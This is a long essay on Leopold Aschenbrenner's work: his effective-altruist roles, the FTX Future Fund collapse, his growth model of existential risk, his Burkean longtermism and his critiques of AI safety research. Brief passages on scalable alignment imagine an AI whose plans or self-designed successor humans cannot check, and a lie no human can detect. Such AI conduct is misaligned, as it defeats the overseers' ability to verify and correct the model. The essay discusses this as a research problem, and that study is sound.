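# Leopold Aschenbrenner, effective altruism and longtermism

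## His work in effective altruist institutions and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born writer and investor focused on artificial intelligence. He graduated from Columbia University at 19, spent most of 2022 helping to give away a cryptocurrency billionaire's money, and later joined the AI company OpenAI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on how soon AI might overtake human intelligence and what the United States should do about it. He also runs an investment fund of the same name. Varun (2026) recounts in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the fund lost about $35 billion in July 2026 and survived.

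Aschenbrenner got several of his early positions through effective altruism (EA), and people in and around the movement disagree about his current relationship to it. In a 2025 Fortune profile, a former OpenAI researcher said of some of those most worried about AI that "they basically think he sold out." Others accept most of his predictions and are glad that he spread them. The disagreement arises partly because people confuse separate questions. Aschenbrenner could have belonged to the movement without trusting its donors, and he could care about the far future, as many of its members do, while rejecting their usual approach to the dangers of AI.

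Effective altruism is a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. A donor who takes it seriously might estimate how much it costs various charities to save one life, and therefore buy malaria nets for strangers abroad instead of supporting a local hospital.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists hold it, though effective altruism doesn't require it. Aschenbrenner gave an example of the reasoning when the podcaster Ben Yeoh asked him about longtermism in a 2021 interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*. Human civilisation might last millions more years, perhaps a billion. Economic growth of 1% a year instead of 2% for a century would somewhat delay whatever humanity eventually achieves, but extinction would prevent it altogether, which a longtermist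 would consider a far greater loss.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone is a clear example. Aschenbrenner counted only the extreme and improbable versions of climate change as existential. He thought the most likely outcome might reduce national income by a few percentage points and cause major disruption, but that people would adapt.

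### From Columbia to Oxford

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia at 15, after skipping grades at a German school he disliked, and majored in mathematics, statistics and economics. Fortune reports that he co-founded the university's EA chapter while there. This is the clearest sign in his record that he belonged to the movement, since people with only a casual interest do not usually start a student group.

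He was next involved with the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre where philosophers and economists worked on questions that effective altruists care about. Descriptions of his role vary. Fortune describes him as an intern during his Columbia years who wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell; Yeoh introduced him in 2021 as a researcher there; Aschenbrenner writes on his website only that he "did research on economic growth". He also told Yeoh that he would spend the following year as a research fellow at Forethought, a related body, to continue thinking about the long term. If he took up the fellowship, he cannot have held it for long, because the Future Fund opened in February 2022. Some accounts also say he contributed to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, argued for longtermism to a general audience.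 Neither Fortune's profile nor Aschenbrenner's biography on his website mentions the book, and his part in it remains unclear.

A second influence, from outside the movement, was the economist Tyler Cowen. He came across a long mathematical paper on economic growth and existential risk that Aschenbrenner had written as an undergraduate, praised it on his website and asked readers to put him in touch with its author. Aschenbrenner wrote to him. By Aschenbrenner's account to Yeoh, Cowen replied by asking whether he could come to Washington that same day for a conference. The conference was for people who held grants from Emergent Ventures, Cowen's programme for unusual individuals, and Cowen decided on the spot that it was only fair to give Aschenbrenner, then 17, a grant too.

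The grant later paid for a stay in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Aschenbrenner most valued the company of driven, odd people who were building things off the standard career path. Cowen also talked him out of graduate school. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) that the two met through Cowen's circle as students. Aschenbrenner launched his essays on Patel's show. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe and later an investor in the fund, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021. So by the time Aschenbrenner took a job with an effective altruist funder, he already had friends and patrons elsewhere and did not depend on the movement for an audience.

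In the same 2021 interview, Aschenbrenner praised EA for making people think hard about the roughly 80,000 hours of a working life, but he also called it "somewhat a defective religion". He said the movement has grand aims but attracts people who question everything and encourages them to keep doing so, until their doubts lead them to abandon whatever they were doing. He wanted people to settle on something and commit to it.

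He also disagreed with other effective altruists about AI, though readers of *Situational Awareness* may be surprised that he was the more skeptical side. He told Yeoh that society at large underrated AI but that the effective altruists he talked to probably overrated it. He thought a language model with human-level ability was plausible within five to ten years and guessed that it would matter about as much as the internet had. He found talk of economies suddenly growing by 20% a year crazy. But he stressed how unsure he was, and for that reason kept AI among his top worries. Months later he went to work for a foundation that made AI one of its main causes, which is one reason not to infer his opinions from his employers' priorities.

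### How the Future Fund worked

The FTX Future Fund was a longtermist grantmaker funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to spend at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, in 2022. Aschenbrenner recalled a larger figure in his interview with Patel, saying that he and his colleagues thought they would "give away billions of dollars" and rebuild philanthropy from first principles.

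Aschenbrenner recalls that the Future Fund's causes were biosecurity (defence against pandemics, natural or engineered), AI, and finding exceptional people to work on hard problems. Its handful of staff could not vet hundreds of proposals the way a large foundation does, so the fund spread the work. It took applications through an open call, its staff sought out some of the larger grants themselves, and it gave budgets to outsiders, called regrantors, who recommended grants on their own judgement. The fund aimed to move quickly, and academics used to waiting six months for an answer wrote in, amazed at how fast and simple the process was. Aschenbrenner concluded that a little encouragement and an easy process can get people to do great things.

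The Future Fund reported in its mid-year update that it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by the end of June 2022. By September, its website listed a total of around $160 million, well above the minimum it had set itself but far below the maximum. These totals were commitments, and fulfilling them depended on the donor's ability to pay.

Patel told Aschenbrenner that he had been 18 and one of four people in charge of deploying billions. Aschenbrenner did not dispute this, but the numbers need correcting. He graduated at 19 in 2021, before the Future Fund existed, so he was at least 19 when it opened and at least 20 when it closed. Five people signed its resignation letter, though four may have been the head count earlier in the year. The fund planned to deploy billions but did not get that far. It is still remarkable that a recent graduate had a say over more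 than $100 million.

Accounts differ on how close Aschenbrenner was to Bankman-Fried. He told Patel that "we were our own thing", a separate entity based in the Bay Area that did not work with the business. Critics who brought up his past when his hedge fund crashed in 2026 described him as a young man helping Bankman-Fried run a charity out of a penthouse in the Bahamas, and *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) repeated that description. FTX did have its headquarters there. But location says little about the Future Fund's independence, because Bankman-Fried was its only donor and had opinions about its grants, and it could not pay anyone when his company failed.

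### The collapse

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay them. On 10 November, a day before the company filed for bankruptcy, Nick Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill posted their resignation on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

They wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded it. They condemned in the strongest terms any deception FTX's leaders might have engaged in, but wrote that they did not yet have a full picture. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

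The five wrote that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed, and that they could only offer to answer questions in a personal capacity. Grantees who had hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised a grant were now without the money. Those who had already been paid might have to return it, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the best-known EA organisations, agreed in late 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million.

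Fortune describes the money behind the Future Fund as essentially looted from FTX's account holders, but says there is no evidence that anyone on the fund's staff, which included Aschenbrenner, knew this or did anything illegal. This leaves open whether they should have been more suspicious, a question Aschenbrenner took up himself.

### What he says he learned

In 2024, Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether there had been early signs. Aschenbrenner answered that he had not known Bankman-Fried was a fraud and would never have worked there if he had. But he said he had known that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks, was narcissistic and did not tolerate disagreement well. By the end the two were not getting along, because Aschenbrenner had pointed out that some biosecurity grants Bankman-Fried liked for being "cool and flashy" were not cost-effective. Aschenbrenner had excused all this as the way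 successful chief executives behave. He concluded that attending to people's characters, including those of the people one works for, can save a lot of pain later.

This account comes from one man, who gave it to a friend a year and a half later, and nobody else has confirmed the clash over biosecurity. It is not especially flattering to him, since he admits that he saw the warning signs and explained them away.

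Many effective altruists drew the same lesson. An EA Forum contributor who listed Aschenbrenner among them agreed that some shift in that direction is sensible, but said that judging character is far easier in retrospect. The contributor argued that anyone who believes the lesson should be able to name the people they are avoiding now because something about them seems off, even without strong evidence of wrongdoing, and that few who announced the lesson have done so.

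Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose that one big donor in fifty is a fraud, that every fraud is reckless, vain and impatient of criticism, and that a quarter of honest donors are too. Then only about one in thirteen donors who fit the description is a fraud, and a charity that turned them all away would refuse a lot of honest money. Aschenbrenner could answer that he was talking about whom to work for, that people can turn down a job without proof of a crime, and that a narcissist who cannot bear disagreement is a bad employer even if he is honest with money. The lesson is still useful advice for someone choosing a job, but it is a weak way to catch frauds.

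In the comments under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues, a former employee of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, rejected the idea that the problem was mainly an appetite for risk. The employee had been more struck by Bankman-Fried's disregard for legal structures and safeguards, and his belief that rules did not apply to him. These traits may have been better warning signs, since they are rarer among honest founders and bear more directly on whether someone will misuse other people's money. Yet the same employee had liked Bankman-Fried on first meeting him, had noticed no red flags, and had made excuses for him during their first month or two of working together. On this view, charisma impairs the kind of judgement that Aschenbrenner recommends.

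It is disputed whether the Future Fund had heard about such things. Kerry Vaughan, another commenter, wrote that complaints about Bankman-Fried had circulated among EA leaders after a group of Alameda's staff quit together in its early days, and that some members of the Future Fund knew of the complaints. Vaughan did not name those members or accuse them of knowing about fraud, and a second former employee disputed parts of the story. Aschenbrenner was an undergraduate when the staff quit.

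Aschenbrenner criticized a funder and the habit, which he shared, of excusing successful founders. If anything, his criticism relies on the principles of effective altruism: the objection that a grant does too little good for its cost is the standard effective altruist objection, and in his telling Bankman-Fried ignored it. In the days after the collapse, one commenter under the letter went further, arguing that Bankman-Fried probably never saw himself as breaking the principles he professed, which would make them dangerous to hold however reasonable they sounded. The former Alameda employee who had described Bankman-Fried's contempt for rules did not blame EA, and suspected that he had always cared more about power than about doing good, but warned readers to put hardly any weight on that guess. Aschenbrenner's remarks fit the second view better, but he did not argue for it. Patel had asked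 only about early signs, and the whole exchange on Bankman-Fried lasted a few minutes.

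## His longtermism: economic growth, existential risk and Edmund Burke

Aschenbrenner did longtermist research before he joined the Future Fund and continued after it collapsed. The mathematical paper that impressed Cowen was *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), which Aschenbrenner drafted during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on threats to humanity's survival. He posted the draft on the EA Forum in September 2019 as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and it became a Global Priorities Institute working paper in 2020. Trammell, who supervised him, co-wrote the later versions.

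Aschenbrenner wanted to know whether economic growth makes humanity more or less likely to destroy itself. Growth pays for vaccines but also for laboratories that can engineer a plague. He concluded that growth makes the world more dangerous for a while, but that slowing it would probably be worse.

### How the growth model works

Aschenbrenner divides the economy into two sectors. One produces consumption, the goods people enjoy. The other produces safety, which is anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as better locks on nuclear weapons or stricter containment in laboratories. In each sector, workers make the goods and scientists discover ideas that make the workers more productive. Society decides how many people do each job in each sector.

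The danger at any time depends on the total output of both sectors:

δₜ = δ̄ · Cₜᵋ · Hₜ⁻ᵝ

Here δₜ is the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in year t. C is total consumption, H is total safety output, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety output lowers it. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. With those values, doubling consumption alone raises the yearly risk by about 32%, and doubling both consumption and safety output raises it by about 7%. A society that spends a fixed share on safety therefore becomes less safe as it grows. To keep the risk constant while its consumption doubles, it needs about two and a half times as much safety output.

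Richer people are willing to buy that extra safety. As people consume more, they gain less from each extra dollar of consumption, and another year of life becomes worth more to them. Aschenbrenner writes γ for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. When γ is above 1, which most empirical studies support, the value people put on a year of life grows faster than their consumption. In his simulation γ is 1.5, and a person who consumes $20,000 a year might value a year of life at four times their annual consumption, or $80,000. By his formula, if the same person's consumption quadrupled, they would value a year of life at ten times their new consumption, or $800,000. The people in the model are selfish and impatient, and they buy protection for their own sake, without caring about future generations.

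At first nearly everyone produces consumption goods, and existential risk rises. As people get richer, they move workers, and later scientists, into safety. The risk keeps rising for some time, then peaks and falls toward zero, forming an upside-down U. Aschenbrenner placed the present on the rising side, in a "time of perils" in which humanity can destroy itself but does not yet spend enough on safety. Faster growth gets people to the peak and past it sooner.

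The upside-down U appears only for some values of the exponents:

| Condition | What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Falls toward zero, even if the share spent on safety never changes | Above zero |
| ε moderately above β, γ above 1 | Rises, peaks, then falls toward zero | Above zero |
| ε moderately above β, γ at most 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
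| (ε − β)/β greater than αλ/(1 − φ) | Grows even if nearly everyone works on safety | Zero |

In the bottom row, α, λ and φ describe research. Together they measure how much a growing population of scientists raises productivity in the long run, and Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2. A growing population enlarges the economy and its dangers, but it also supplies more scientists. If the dangers grow faster than safety research can offset them, catastrophe is certain whatever society does. At the low end of the range, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 are enough to make catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside because no action could change the outcome. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied on the forum that a doomed civilisation might still last tens of millions of years and be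 well worth prolonging. Aschenbrenner said he wanted to think more about that.

The longtermist case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on whether the time of perils ends. If humanity faced a 1% risk every year forever, it could expect to last about another century, and removing all of this year's risk would add only about one year. If the risk were instead going to fall to almost nothing, surviving this year might lead to millions more. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this kind of argument in *High risk, low reward*. According to a summary on the EA Forum, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that the perils will end, but it doesn't persuade him. He thinks the worst risks plausibly come more from new technology than from consumption, and he doubts that real societies will behave as well as the model requires.

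### Whether speed helps

If a dangerous stage of history lasts 100 years and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving it. If faster growth shortens the stage to 50 years, the chance rises to 61%.

Now suppose the danger comes from inventing things. Humanity must pass through 100 new technologies, and each has a 1% chance of destroying it at the moment of discovery. The chance of survival is 37% whether the inventions take 100 years or 50, so going faster does not make humanity safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal black one, and a reader of the forum thread pointed out in 2019 that drawing faster does not change how many black balls are in the urn.

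Trammell agreed that the model left this out. He guessed that most of the present danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, and that if the current hazard were 1% per century, stopping growth might reduce it to 0.8%. In a rewritten *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) then built the distinction into the theory by separating state risk, the danger from the existing level of technology, from transition risk, the danger from developing new technology. Faster development leaves total transition risk unchanged if doubling the pace exactly doubles the yearly danger, but raises it if the yearly danger more than doubles, unless better precautions make up for the increase.

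Presumably some of the risk comes with each year and some with each new technology. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of AI development, half of the baseline risk is state risk. If we split the example above the same way, with a 0.5% risk per year and 0.5% per technology, halving the time raises the probability of survival from 0.37 to 0.47. That is less than half the gain we get if all the risk is yearly.

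The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI could easily be such a case, if companies improve it faster than anyone learns to control it. Gan (2026) works through a version for AI companies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A pause stops the danger from building stronger models but leaves the danger from models already in use, so its value depends on how much protection safety researchers can produce in the meantime.

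Timing is also a problem. In the 2024 simulation, the yearly risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. Another participant in the forum thread observed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of faster growth never materialise. Aschenbrenner could pass over this more easily in 2021, when he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet, than after he came to expect superintelligence within the decade.

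### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a more basic objection, which a commenter named Buck copied into the thread in November 2020. Shulman wrote that Aschenbrenner treats safety policy as a choice humanity makes collectively, weighing consumption against danger, and that this is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that a world that chose collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, would have learned from SARS and stopped COVID-19 at the start, and would not pressure companies or governments to take risks with AI.

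In the real world, a country that pays for safety gets only a fraction of the benefit, and its politicians care more about their own terms of office. Countries also fear each other, and Shulman argued that a state afraid of being conquered will spend money on dangerous technology however rich its citizens are.

Fear of rivals undermines the model more than selfishness does. Selfish countries still get richer and still come to value their citizens' lives more, so they should eventually spend more on safety, though later and less than they ought to. By a rough estimate from the 2024 equations, using the simulation's values, a planner who counted only a tenth of the benefits of survival would in the long run accept about six times as much risk, but the risk would still fall. Rivalry can break the link between wealth and safety altogether, because frightened countries can spend their extra wealth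 on weapons.

Trammell had noticed the gap a year before Buck's comment, when Aschenbrenner first posted the draft, and suggested that someone compare a single global decision with decisions made country by country. The 2024 version does not make this comparison. In it, technology grows at a given rate and a single planner decides how much possible consumption to give up for safety. This addresses part of Thorstad's criticism, since the danger now depends on the level of technology and the precautions people take, but it does not address Shulman's. The estimated benefit of speed is also small. If the yearly risk is 0.1% today, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving, and jumping ten years ahead adds about 0.7 percentage points.

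Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that they assumed optimal policy, and that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the result. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect catastrophic risks even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appeal to longtermism. They also say that their paper doesn't argue against regulating dangerous technology, since growth helps largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. But they think slowing technology reduces total risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time; an arms race looks like such a failure.

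In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". This claim is more careful than the 2019 one because it allows that growth can be too fast. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be lower than today's. Shulman's objection also still applies, because the safety spending that makes growth protective depends on "a planner's willingness to pay".

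Other economists have begun to include rivals in their models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety advances at a fixed speed. Going beyond what is safe exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder when a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, Shulman was right that wealth is not the key variable, though rivals who understand the danger may be better able to avoid a race than his objection suggests.

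### Burkean longtermism

Aschenbrenner saw growth as a partial substitute for moral persuasion. In a popular article on the research, which Thingfinder (2020) quotes, he wrote that making people richer "can accomplish similar goals as trying to persuade people to adopt different values", and gave longtermism as an example of such values. He shared longtermists' goal of a society that protects its future, but he did not think everyone had to accept their philosophy first.

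Aschenbrenner set out his own philosophy in *Burkean Longtermism*, an essay on his blog. Edmund Burke was an 18th-century statesman and critic of the French Revolution who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Aschenbrenner writes that he is friends with many "hardcore" longtermists, who think about quintillions of future people spread across the galaxy, and that he has "strong sympathies" for their view. He then presents a different view in seven propositions.

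Aschenbrenner's case for caring about the future starts from what his generation will hand down to its children and grandchildren. He credits his sense of time to his great-grandmother, who told him about the firebombing of Dresden and about her father's decade as a prisoner of war in Siberia. Longtermists usually argue from impartiality instead, saying that a person born in a million years counts as much as one alive today and that there could be vastly more people in the future. Aschenbrenner's motive is probably easier to feel than impartiality, but it may not extend as far into the future, because someone who cares about the future through a chain of descendants has less reason to let people a billion years away dominate every decision.

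He adds that people who inherit something valuable should presume in favour of the habits and institutions that came with it. "Tradition is smarter than you," he writes. Standard longtermism doesn't require this presumption, so a longtermist can judge an old institution by its expected effects, like any other institution.

His third proposition is humility. Later generations have rejected many of their ancestors' most fervent beliefs, and he expects ours to fare no better, so he distrusts conclusions that people reach by pure reason. Standard longtermists worry about uncertainty too, but many respond by multiplying the enormous value of the future by the chance of saving it, so that even a small chance can justify a large effort. Aschenbrenner also doubts the argument that gives the future such enormous value.

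His fourth proposition is that he would rather trust competition, experiment and the correction of errors. He is closer to his friends here than he suggests, since MacAskill also warned against locking in one generation's values in *What We Owe the Future*.

The disagreement is sharper over deliberate attempts to steer the future. Aschenbrenner imagines a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have decided that the best way to help posterity was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He suspects that future generations will view our own grand plans as we view that one. A standard longtermist could agree that such plans often go wrong and still look for the exceptional one worth the risk.

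The sixth proposition is that people should rely on history instead, promoting what has done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guarding against long-standing threats such as war, plague and tyranny. Longtermists often give priority to new dangers, above all AI. Finally, he stresses that civilisation is fragile and can easily fall into barbarism. A standard longtermist considers a collapse from which humanity recovers much less serious than extinction, but someone who aims to preserve an inheritance would consider it a disaster in itself.

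His practical priorities follow from this. He places authoritarian China first on a list of further concerns and compares it with Nazism and Stalinism, years before he wrote about a race with China in *Situational Awareness*. This worry could not have come from his growth model, because in a footnote he had excluded the permanent spread of authoritarian rule from the catastrophes it covers. Falling birth rates come next, a concern consistent with the model, in which safety technology stops improving when the population stops growing. He also teases longtermists for caring about the next billion years but becoming absorbed in short-term concerns such as making sure AI goes well, which later absorbed him too.

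The essay, which does not mention FTX, probably dates from 2021. If so, Aschenbrenner praised tradition shortly before joining a foundation that hoped to rebuild philanthropy from first principles. FTX's collapse may have strengthened his doubts about grand schemes, but he disagreed with the movement before then, and had called EA a defective religion in his 2021 interview with Yeoh.

### Risks without a precedent

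Tradition carries information because people try many things and drop the ones that fail. This works only if somebody survives the failure, so tradition can't contain lessons from human extinction. A long record of survival is also weak evidence of safety, because any society able to check its record will find that it has survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a historian's claim that the idea of man-made extinction barely existed 300 years ago. If so, customs about it have had no time to develop.

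A Burkean can reply that new dangers are partly like old ones. Quarantine is centuries old and would help against an engineered virus. People also know a good deal about what happens when a ruler controls an army and nobody can remove him, and this would apply to a ruler who controlled a superintelligent AI. The reply is convincing for dangers that come from human beings, but it is of little use for alignment, the problem of making a new kind of machine do what its designers intend.

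Aschenbrenner's own principles favour caution where there is no precedent. People who rely on correcting their errors need those errors to be small enough to correct, which seems to favour developing an unprecedented technology slowly. Yet he uses his growth model to argue for speed, on the ground that delay prolongs the danger. He might reply that growth has a good record, but in the same essay he remarks that stagnation has arguably been the historical norm. Rapid growth is about two centuries old, and by his own account humanity became able to destroy itself during that time.

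### Burke in 2026

Aschenbrenner still talks about Burke. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026), published in Fortune in November 2026, reported remarks Aschenbrenner had made to The New Yorker. He said he especially admires Burke, who predicted nine years before Napoleon took power that a military strongman would end the French Revolution, and he fears that AI could lead to something similar. He again credited his great-grandmother, now in her early nineties, with his sense that turbulent times will return. He tells his younger sisters to study the classics.

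The remarks are good evidence that his interest in Burke has outlasted his student years, and that he still thinks about tyranny through European history and his own family. They are weaker evidence that he is still a Burkean longtermist. In Lutz's account he discusses the coming years, and predicts that 2027 will be the last that feels "a little normal". He could also fear a Napoleon without valuing the distant future or distrusting ambitious plans to shape it.

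## His criticism of the AI safety community, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, about four months after resigning from the Future Fund, Aschenbrenner posted an essay on the EA Forum called *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He thought the AI safety community, made up of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, was far too small and mostly working on the wrong things. The community overlaps with effective altruism, but many of its members are not effective altruists.

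Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay that from afar "it seems like there is a well-funded EA-industrial-complex" devoted to AI risk, and that a person watching might have developed a slight distaste for it. He said he had thought so too a couple of years earlier, which fits what he told Yeoh in 2021, when he thought effective altruists overrated AI. After seeing the field up close, he concluded that hardly anyone was working on the central problem. The phrase "EA-industrial-complex" sounds like an attack on EA when quoted alone, but he was telling effective altruists, on their own forum, that they were doing too little about a problem they already cared about.

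### Too few people, too much theory

Aschenbrenner estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in early 2023, compared with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. Roughly seven of OpenAI's 400 or so employees were on its team for scalable alignment, the problem of controlling systems too capable for people to check.

He gave the example of a future model that proposes a complicated plan for running a business, where the owner wants to know whether any of it breaks the law. Developers were aligning their models by having people rate the answers, but a rater who can't follow the plan can't tell whether it is lawful. In a more worrying version, the model designs its own successor and a method for keeping that successor safe, and nobody can judge whether the method works.

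Aschenbrenner thought that little existing research dealt with this. In his view, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was trying to solve the problem with "galaxy-brained math proofs", although progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks. Other researchers were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. He compared this to doing fundamental physics with particle colliders two hours before someone starts a nuclear reactor. He was even more skeptical of abstract work on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field.

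Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies had the most plausible plan, which was to use human ratings as far as possible, then use AI systems to help people supervise, and then have barely aligned AIs do alignment research. He thought it had a real chance of working, but he called it embarrassing that nobody had anything better and said it ought to be "Plan B or Plan E".

He was nevertheless optimistic. He argued that the effort put into alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He wanted researchers to find methods that might work on superhuman systems and test them on existing models. He also wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. He expected the public to recognise the danger of AI suddenly,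 as it had with Covid-19 in March 2020.

The argument from low effort is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than his heading, "Alignment is a solvable problem". If nobody has tried hard, past failure is weak evidence either way. We would still need a reason to think a bigger effort would succeed.

### Replies in the comments

One commenter on the EA Forum agreed with about 80% of the essay but rejected this premise. The commenter argued that people, companies and countries want incompatible things, and animals have interests too, so no AI could be aligned with all of them. Believing otherwise might be dangerous, the commenter said, because it encourages companies to keep developing AI in the hope that a solution will arrive in time. The commenter thought effective altruists were too optimistic about aligning AI and too pessimistic about stopping it.

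Another participant replied that an AI that followed the will of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. Aschenbrenner wanted something even narrower, an AI that reliably does what its operator tells it. Human disagreement doesn't make that impossible, but it makes the choice of operator extremely important. He said little about who that should be in 2023, but a year later he proposed the US government.

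A better technical objection appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Researchers can make AI more capable by finding one method that works, and they can try again when something breaks. But to make AI safe, they have to find all the ways it could go wrong, and they may not get a second attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. If so, adding machine learning researchers would do less for safety than it has done for capability.

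How much this matters depends on whether the dangerous failures of future systems resemble the failures of present ones. A LessWrong commenter who accused Aschenbrenner of "somewhat strawmanning everyone" also thought he was unclear on this point. A lie that no human can detect might be an extreme case of the false answers that models already give, in which case experiments on existing models would be informative, or it might be a new problem. The commenter leaned towards the first view but expected many methods that depend on human checking to stop working.

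The charge of caricature is fair in MIRI's case. As another reader pointed out, its earlier researchers had hoped to design new kinds of AI that would be easier to align, and someone who knew only Aschenbrenner's summary might think they expected decision theory to fix deep learning. He was fairer to the companies, since he listed the merits of their plan before attacking it.

His figures are now out of date. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. That is nearly four times as many people as he counted in all of technical AI safety, though most of the signatories presumably do other work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now regards alignment as the core problem of AI research, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase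 in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

The technical problem remains open. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. He hopes that AIs will work out the answer while rapidly improving one another. Aschenbrenner wanted to demote much the same hope to Plan B or Plan E.

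### His year at OpenAI

Later in 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. He and his colleagues ran an experiment of the kind he had asked for, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The stronger model often outperformed its supervisor. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information, and dissolved the team a month later. He told Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that what had actually angered the company was his memo warning board members that foreign spies could steal its secrets. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure and disputed his account of its security. In a blog post that shares the title of Aschenbrenner's series,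 *Situational Awareness*, his former teammate Aaronson writes only that he left "under disputed circumstances".

### AGI realism

Two months after the dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which based its forecast on trends. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had roughly the same effect. Together they amounted to a tenfold gain each year, or ten thousandfold over four years. In the four years up to GPT-4, models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, and he expected a jump of similar size by about 2027. He thought AI could then do any job that a person can do remotely, including AI research, and that superintelligence might follow about a year later.

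He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. A thief who copied the finished model would get the same advantage without any of the owner's precautions. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an EA Forum post, says that American safety work would therefore be mostly irrelevant if someone else stole the model.

Aschenbrenner also saw a lead over China as a safety measure, because the leading country could use part of it to be more careful. A country 18 months ahead could pause for six months to work on alignment and still keep its lead, which would be impossible if it were only two months ahead.

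In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he described two camps and placed himself in neither. He gave those he called doomers a lot of credit for seeing AGI coming years before others did. But he thought their ideas had become rigid and lost touch with how deep learning works, and that they ignored the threat from authoritarian states. He rejected "rabid claims of 99% odds of doom" and calls to pause AI indefinitely. He agreed with the other camp, the effective accelerationists (e/accs), who want AI to advance without restraint, that progress must continue. But he called them "a sham" for dismissing the risks by claiming that AI will never be much more than a chatbot.

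He called his own position AGI realism. Its adherents believe that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable if serious people take charge. A governance expert told Fortune (2025) that the ideas in the essays were already common wisdom.

Aschenbrenner picked an easy target by attacking odds of 99%. Many people in the AI safety community think catastrophe is much less likely than that and still want to slow down, because even a 10% chance of losing everything is a good reason to wait. To answer them, he needs to argue instead that waiting is impossible or would make things worse.

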